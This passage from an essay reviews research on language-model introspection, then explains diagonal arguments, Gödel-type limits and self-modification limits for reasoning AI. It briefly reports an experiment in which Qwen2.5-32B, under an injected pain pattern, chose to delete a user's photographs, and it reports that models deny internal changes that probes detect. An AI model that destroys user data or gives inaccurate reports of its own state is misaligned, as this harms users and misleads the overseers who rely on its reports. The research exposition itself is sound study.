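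This shows that the models can't identify the source of a disturbance, but they may still be aware of their own states. A person can know that they are dizzy without knowing whether a drug or a fairground ride caused it. Singh and colleagues grant this. They conclude only that success in Lindsey's test can't by itself establish introspection, and don't claim that the models lack it. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a kind of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's conditions.

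### States that models fail to report

The most thorough negative result comes from Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested eight open models from seven families, ranging from half a billion to 15 billion weights. Ferrara altered one part of a model's computation while the model worked on an ordinary test question, then asked it whether anything had changed. Ferrara compared the answers with those from three controls: runs with no alteration, runs with random alterations meant to disrupt the output equally, and a copy of the model that saw only the text.

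The models did no better than guessing. Using their answers to tell an altered run from an unaltered one, one would correctly identify the altered run 50.07 per cent of the time. The result is precise enough to rule out an advantage over guessing of more than 0.15 percentage points.

The models nevertheless contained information about the alterations. Where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the alterations, a probe detected them with 95.8 per cent accuracy in one model and 75 per cent in the other. A model trained to report such alterations classified 100 altered and 100 unaltered runs without a mistake, and the alterations in this test had not been used in training. One untrained model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration. Choosing the run with the lower confidence would identify the altered one 64.7 per cent of the time.

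*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) tested a state that might matter more to a model. Other researchers had found a pattern of activations that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness or fear. When this pattern was injected, Qwen2.5-32B chose to delete a user's photographs rather than turn on a desk lamp in at least 80 per cent of trials, compared with at most 29 per cent for the sadness pattern. This doesn't show that the model feels pain, but the state has consequences a user would want to know about.

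When a pattern representing pain was injected into Qwen2.5-32B, the model named it in none of 2,880 trials. Two smaller models almost never named it either, and did no better than they could have by reading their own altered text. Keeping the pattern active during the question made little difference at the strength used in the original research. Yet a probe of the internal activations could distinguish pain from sadness almost perfectly at the point where the report began.

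The label "pain" may be part of the problem. When the smaller models completed "I feel" under this pattern, they often called themselves guilty or worthless, and Ferrara found no words for physical pain in 160 completions. A model in that state might reasonably not choose "pain" from a list. But the label can't be the whole problem, because the model could also have said that something had changed. Without special training to stop it denying feelings, Qwen2.5-32B reported no change in any of 17,640 answers.

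### Predicting one's own answers

Some researchers test self-knowledge without altering a model, by comparing how well it predicts its own behaviour with how well other models do. One task in *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name the seventh word of their reply to a prompt without writing out the reply first. Across four tasks, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, a difference that would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 could also predict immediately what it would choose in a moral dilemma after long reasoning. These predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemma were.

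A model has an advantage in predicting its own behaviour because the prediction and the behaviour come from the same weights. If asked for the seventh word of its reply, it may begin to work out the reply internally and read off that word, much as a program can run its own text on an input. Another model with the same text can't do this as well, so the advantage is a form of privileged access. Singh and colleagues accept that a similar earlier result shows privileged access, but note that a model can simulate itself without representing anything about its own states.

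### Training models to describe themselves

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chose between washing machines that differed in five attributes, including price and noise. Each character gave the five attributes randomly chosen weights. Because the weights were random and the training data contained only choices, neither common sense nor a description in the data could reveal them.

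The researchers then asked the models to state the preferences as numbers. Partway through training, the choices of a model with 32 billion weights already followed the intended preferences closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its stated preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. With three times as much training, the correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences accurately without being trained to do so.

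A model with 14 billion weights made good choices but described them badly. It described them much better when Atkinson and colleagues let training change only some of its early layers. They suggest that the preferences have to be stored early in the network, where the parts that produce words can use them. In 32 pairs of models, the accurate reporters also used more of the same components for both choosing and reporting than the inaccurate ones did. This is good evidence of grounding but not of strict privileged access, because the researchers worked out each model's preferences from its choices, and any observer with enough of the choices could do the same.

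Training on explanations can have a similar effect. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The resulting explanations often fitted the trained model's own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the model it was supposed to explain, but only while the two models behaved similarly enough.

So far, such training works within narrow limits. Ferrara trained models to report some injected states and tested them on others. Llama's answer for most of the new states was "nothing", and for the rest it was mainly the label of a similar state from training. *Training models to predict and explain their in the wild* argues that training models to explain the causes of their behaviour hasn't yet been shown to carry over to a truly new task. Developers want to know, for instance, why a model wrote insecure code, and that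 question has far more possible answers than any of the experiments allowed.

### Why the results differ

The choice of task can reverse the result for a single model. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B identified which of ten positions contained an injected concept 44 per cent of the time, but in Ferrara's it almost never named the injected pain. Zou and colleagues used the layer, strength and concepts that suited the model best, and the model only had to identify a position. In Rubin and colleagues' study, moving the injection from the first layer to the seventh cut the model's accuracy from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent.

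Differences between tasks also explain why studies seem to disagree about what models can do before they are trained as assistants. Rubin and colleagues found that such a model could locate an injection, while other studies found that such models can't tell whether there was one. Rubin and colleagues scored only the nine sentence numbers, so their model never had to decide whether there had been an injection.

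A larger model is not always better at reporting its internal states. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, while the smaller but newer Qwen3 32B did. Training probably explains some of this difference, since it can teach a model to deny having internal states.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal disturbance as introspection, while Singh and colleagues require evidence of a separate process that represents the model's states. The two groups could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether models introspect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes the middle position that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but isn't universal or reliable.

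### Present models and limits in principle

Some current models can report a large artificial change to their activations, and occasionally they can say what the change was. A developer shouldn't treat a model's denial as evidence that nothing is wrong, because models deny changes that a probe detects easily. There is much less evidence on whether models can report their ordinary processing, where researchers haven't changed anything and don't know the right answer in advance.

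These failures don't show that models can't report their internal states in principle. In Ferrara's experiments, the information was already in the activations, and a model learned to report it correctly after brief training. The untrained models therefore lacked a habit or connection that training can supply. The experiments also didn't include the most capable models of late 2026. Lindsey's best results came from the newest models in that study, which date from 2025, and most of the negative results come from much smaller models.

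The successes also don't show that a model could report its state completely. An answer that picks one of nine sentences carries at most about 3.2 bits of information. The model that gave those answers has 64 layers, each of which passes on 5,120 numbers for every token, for a total of 327,680. Better training could make a model's reports cover more of these numbers, or the ones that matter most for safety, but it couldn't remove the limit described earlier on how much of its own state a system can record.

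## Whether something always remains unknown

Critics of the futurist claim conclude from results like these that a system able to know things about itself can never know all of them. This may mean that at each stage of its growth, the system has some truth about itself that it can't settle, or that it can never settle one particular truth, however much it grows. The first doesn't imply the second, since the system may settle each truth at a later stage. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the rest.

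Something always remains unknown to a reasoner confined to one consistent theory, because it can't prove that the theory's version of program P never halts. Every stronger consistent theory has the same limit, with its own version of P.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* states the thesis more strongly. It argues that a system below a certain threshold is too simple to refer to itself, so it can't express questions about its own limits, while the power that lets a system above the threshold express them also prevents it from answering them. This claim is too strong. Peano arithmetic is above the threshold, and it proves that if it is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. That answer is correct but conditional, and the condition is the only part Peano arithmetic can't prove.

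### What the diagonal arguments share

In 1969 the American mathematician William Lawvere showed that most of the diagonal arguments follow from a single theorem. In his commentary on a later reprint, *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere, 2006), he wrote that he wanted to "demystify" Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Lawvere stated his theorem in category theory, an abstract language for describing mathematical structures, but Higuchi (2025), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, also gives a version that needs only a table.

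The table has one row and one column for each item in some collection, such as all programs. E(a, x) is the answer in row a and column x. Let g be any rule that turns answers into answers, such as swapping yes and no. The theorem is that if every possible way of assigning answers to the columns appears as a row, then g leaves at least one answer unchanged.

1. Apply g to each answer on the diagonal. This gives a new assignment, h(x) = g(E(x, x)).
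2. By assumption, h appears as some row a, so E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
3. In column a, this gives E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)). So g leaves the answer E(a, a) unchanged.

Swapping yes and no changes both answers, so every table of yes-or-no answers is missing at least one possible row. If g must leave something unchanged, the same calculation finds it. The theorem therefore covers both impossibility results and constructions such as the recursion theorem. The table below includes results by the logician Alfred Tarski and the mathematician Georg Cantor, who introduced the diagonal argument in the nineteenth century.

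| Result | Entry in row a, column x | Change g | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor's theorem | Whether x is in set number a | Swap yes and no | Every list of sets of whole numbers leaves one out |
| Halting theorem | A checker's verdict on whether program a halts on x | Swap "halts" and "runs forever" | The checker is wrong about some program |
| Tarski's theorem | Whether formula a is true of the number x | Swap true and false | No formula in the language of arithmetic defines truth for that language |
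| Recursion theorem | The program that a produces from x | Any computable rewriting of programs | Some program behaves exactly as its rewritten version does |

Higuchi stresses that each application of Lawvere's theorem needs its own extra work. Gödel's first theorem, for example, requires a way of numbering statements and of describing substitution inside the theory. The second theorem needs further arguments that Lawvere's theorem doesn't supply. So to show that an AI has a limit, someone citing Lawvere must also say what the rows and answers are, and why the AI would need the missing row.

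A program can correctly decide whether any program's text, including its own, is longer than 1,000 characters. So Yanofsky is too broad when he writes, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, that "there will be trouble when things deal with their own properties". A program can make a prediction about its behaviour false by behaving differently, but it can't change the text it started with.

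### Assumptions and ways out

The contradiction needs four things:

1. There are at least as many columns as rows.
2. Every cell has an answer.
3. The altered diagonal is one of the assignments that the table is supposed to include.
4. Some permitted change leaves no answer as it was.

The first condition is weaker than it may seem. Yanofsky shows that the altered cells don't have to lie on the diagonal, as long as every row has at least one. With three programs, for example, a new program can reverse program 1's answer on input 2, program 2's on input 3 and program 3's on input 1. The new program still differs from all three, although none of them had to examine itself. So forbidding an AI to read its own text doesn't remove the limit.

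Leaving some cells blank avoids the contradiction. In 1975 the philosopher Saul Kripke used blanks to let a language label its own sentences as true. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) applies his method to systems that disclose facts about themselves. Kripke's method starts with no labels and adds them in rounds. "Snow is white" gets the label "true" because snow is white, and then the sentence "'Snow is white' is true" can get it too. After infinitely many rounds, another round adds no new labels. The sentence "This sentence is not true" never gets a label, because its label would have to depend on itself.

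Alpay and Alakkad also state an impossibility theorem, which fails as written. According to the theorem, no consistent theory can have a "transparent" label that applies only to truths and that, for each statement, either applies or doesn't. But a label that applies to no statement meets both conditions. The proof also assumes that the label applies to everything the theory proves.

Leaving blanks also has a limit, which Yanofsky illustrates with the "strong liar", a sentence that calls itself false or meaningless. If it is true, it is false or meaningless, and if it is either of those, it is true. Adding "meaningless" as a third answer doesn't remove the contradiction, because the rule that changes true to false and the other two answers to true leaves no answer unchanged. An AI has the same difficulty with the sentence "This AI never calls this sentence true". It can stay silent about the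 sentence, but if it announces that it will never call the sentence true, it has asserted the sentence.

Another way out is to limit the permitted changes. Higuchi describes a table whose rows, columns and answers are all sets of whole numbers. Each number in a row's set is the code of an instruction. The set {14, 98}, for example, encodes the instructions "always output 4" and "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". It turns the input {1} into {4} and the input {1, 2} into {4, 7}. Adding numbers to the input can add numbers to the output but never remove any.

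Every rule of this kind has a row in the table and leaves some set unchanged. For example, the rule "include 0, and include n + 1 for every n in the input" leaves the set of all whole numbers unchanged. However, no rule of this kind can respond to the absence of something from the input. A row can contain the instruction "output 7 if the input contains 1", but not "output 7 if the input lacks 1". A general AI needs both kinds of instruction, so it could avoid the problem this way only for some of its parts.

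Using probabilities avoids the contradiction without such a restriction, because replacing p with 1 − p leaves 0.5 unchanged. Reflective oracles and logical inductors rely on this. The contradiction returns if the system has to turn each probability into a yes or no.

### Turing's sequences of theories

If a reasoner can always add the truth it lacks, it might lack none after enough additions. Turing investigated how far this could go in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). In the simplest version, stage 0 is Peano arithmetic, and each successor stage adds the axiom that the stage before it is consistent. Stage ω combines all the finite stages. It can't prove its own consistency either, so stage ω + 1 adds that as an axiom, and the sequence continues through larger ordinals.

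Turing proved that for every program that never halts, some version of stage ω + 1 proves that the program never halts. Stage ω + 1 has different versions because the statement "stage ω is consistent" has to include a program that lists the axioms of stage ω, and many programs produce the same list.

A simplified form of the trick shows what this achieves. Suppose that M never halts, but Peano arithmetic can't prove it.

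1. Write a program that lists the axioms of Peano arithmetic while running M alongside. If M ever halts, the program adds 0 = 1 to the list.
2. Since M never halts, the program lists exactly the ordinary axioms.
3. Add the axiom that the statements on this list are consistent.
4. If M halted, the list would contain 0 = 1 and would not be consistent. So the new theory proves that M never halts.

No one can insert 0 = 1 directly into Turing's sequence, but a suitable description of stage ω has the same effect. The new axiom is true, but a reasoner must already know that M never halts to recognise the axiom as the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If M did halt, the same construction would produce a false axiom.

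In *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, Walsh (2021) quotes Turing's verdict that the theorem "as usual is of no value". In *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary*, Welch calls the paper's results equivocal and suggests that they somewhat disappointed Turing.

### Feferman's theorem and the choice of extension

Turing hoped that a similar sequence, built with a somewhat stronger principle than consistency, would prove every truth of arithmetic. The logician Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that it doesn't, but that for every true statement of arithmetic, some sequence built with an even stronger principle reaches a theory that proves it. In such a sequence, each stage adds an axiom for every property that arithmetic can express, which says that if an earlier stage proves that a number has the property, then the number has it.

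Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a much simpler proof:

1. For any statement φ of arithmetic, construct a computable ordering of numbers that has no endless descent exactly when φ is true.
2. Build a sequence of theories along this ordering, with one extra stage at the end. The final theory can prove statements by induction along the ordering.
3. This form of induction implies φ, so the final theory proves φ.

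These steps work even if φ is false, in which case the ordering has an endless descent and the theory still proves φ. A reasoner can therefore use the method safely only if it can tell which orderings have no endless descent. For orderings built this way, that is exactly as hard as telling which statements are true.

The sequences needn't be long. Pakhomov and colleagues show that an ordering of length ω + 1 is enough for any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z", followed by something a computer can check. For statements with two more alternations of "for every" and "there is", a length of ω² + 1 is enough. The difficulty is in choosing the right description of a short sequence.

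No single description of stage ω + 1 proves every true statement that a program never halts. Such a description would be a consistent theory with a computable list of axioms and no version of P, which is impossible. Feferman found endless paths through the possible descriptions, where the descriptions along a path together prove every truth of arithmetic. But Walsh explains that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves.

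### Growth by a fixed rule

A system with no limits on how it can grow could come to know any particular truth of arithmetic, because it could receive that truth as a new axiom. This is not true of an AI that grows by a fixed program and takes in nothing from outside.

Suppose that such an AI adopts a stronger theory every day, and that each theory includes the one before. A single program can run through all the days and list everything the theories prove. This list amounts to one theory, which is sound if every day's theory is sound. The combined theory therefore has its own version of P, which never halts, and the AI never proves this on any day.

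The AI may have the full text of its growth program, including the part that chooses new axioms, but it can't prove that all the theories it will ever adopt are sound. If it could, it would also know that its version of P never halts.

People, experiments or other machines could give the AI an axiom that the growth program would never have added. The argument would then no longer apply to the AI alone, but it would still apply to the AI and its sources together if a single program could produce everything those sources supply.

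### Whether some part must stay unmodified

An argument from April 2026 for a permanent limit is based on self-modification instead of proof. Its premise is that a change counts as a change to the same system only if something outside the change stays fixed and connects the old version with the new. In the argument, three operations represent a system: one updates it, one distinguishes its features, and one produces its description of itself. A superintelligence that can modify everything can also modify how it distinguishes its features, which is the basis of its self-description. It would then have no fixed standard for saying that it is still the same system.

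In the mathematical part of the argument, the system can either update itself and then describe the result, or describe itself and then apply the update to the description. On this argument, any difference between the two results is a large-scale version of the liar paradox.

Two operations can give different results in different orders without creating a contradiction like that of the liar sentence, which would have to be both true and not true. For example, painting a room and then photographing it gives a different picture from photographing the room and then painting the photograph. Someone who wants an accurate picture of the painted room can take a new photograph, and an AI can likewise write a new description of itself after each update.

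The argument also relies on a step from "every part can change" to "no part stays fixed during a change." Suppose an AI consists of two halves. On Monday the left half rewrites the right half, and on Tuesday the new right half rewrites the left. By Wednesday none of the original code remains, although half stayed fixed during each rewrite. The AI can log both changes, and each half can check the other against the specification it had before the rewrite.

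Each change needs something to carry it out. Even if an AI replaces all of its code at once, the processor has to follow its usual rules during the replacement. This limits what a single change can cover, but it does not limit what the AI can know, because the AI may have a complete description of the part that stays fixed.

### Whether the remainder matters

One side of the dispute regards the remainder as contrived sentences. It argues that logicians built P and the Gödel sentences to defeat a theory, and that an AI loses little by leaving them unsettled. Walsh describes a related pattern among theories. Some theories can't be ranked against each other by strength, but all the known examples come from self-reference and other logical tricks. The theories that mathematicians use fall into a single order. Nobody has proved that they must, because nobody has a precise definition of a "natural"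 theory.

However, some unprovable truths about programs aren't contrived in this way. In the 1940s the mathematician Reuben Goodstein studied a procedure that a short program can carry out. The program writes a number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. It replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. Then it writes the result with powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4, subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, it produces 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it also reaches 0, but the number of steps has about 121 million digits.

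A program that computes Goodstein sequences reaches 0 from every starting number. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic can't prove this, although set theory can. An AI that contained this program and reasoned only in Peano arithmetic couldn't prove that one of its own routines always finishes.

The other side of the dispute points to the reasoner's own soundness, which an AI relies on whenever it acts on a proof. This part of what remains unknown is therefore neither contrived nor remote, and it includes more than one fact. Walsh discusses "slow consistency", a statement weaker than the consistency of Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic still can't prove. With the axioms divided into levels, slow consistency means that, for every x, if a certain computation on x finishes, then level x is consistent. The computation takes so long for large x that Peano arithmetic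 can't prove that it always finishes.

The gap matters little to an AI that only needs to prove one fact about its code. It matters more when an AI has to approve a successor that uses the same theory, because the first AI may have to rely on experience or on a system with different assumptions.

### What a second system can settle

A second system can prove a theory consistent without being stronger in every respect. In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using very elementary reasoning and the further principle that a certain ordering, whose length is an ordinal called ε₀, has no endless descending sequence. A system that adds only this principle to a weak theory can prove Peano arithmetic consistent, although it can't prove everything that Peano arithmetic proves.

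But two consistent theories that meet Gödel's conditions can't each prove the other consistent.

1. A can check B's proof that A is consistent, so A proves that B has such a proof.
2. A also proves that if A contained a contradiction, B could check it and prove that A is inconsistent.
3. B would then prove both that A is consistent and that it isn't. So A proves that if A is inconsistent, B is too.
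4. A proves that B is consistent. It therefore proves that A is consistent, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem.

Two agents can also produce a paradox by modelling each other's beliefs. In *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010), Abramsky and Zvesper extend Lawvere's theorem to a puzzle that Adam Brandenburger and Jerome Keisler discovered. In the puzzle, Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong? If she does, the assumption she attributes to Bob is right, so she shouldn't think it wrong. If she doesn't, that assumption is wrong, so she should. The contradiction shows that a model of two agents can't include every combination of beliefs that its language can describe. It doesn't prevent either agent from having accurate beliefs about the other on a narrower range of questions.

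If A and B pool their axioms and the result is sound, they can settle many questions that neither could settle alone. For instance, if B proves A consistent, the pair can prove that A's version of P never halts. They still cannot settle some questions, including whether the combined theory is consistent and whether a program that searches that theory's proofs in the same way as P ever halts. A third system could settle both, but the three together could not settle the same questions about their own combined theory.
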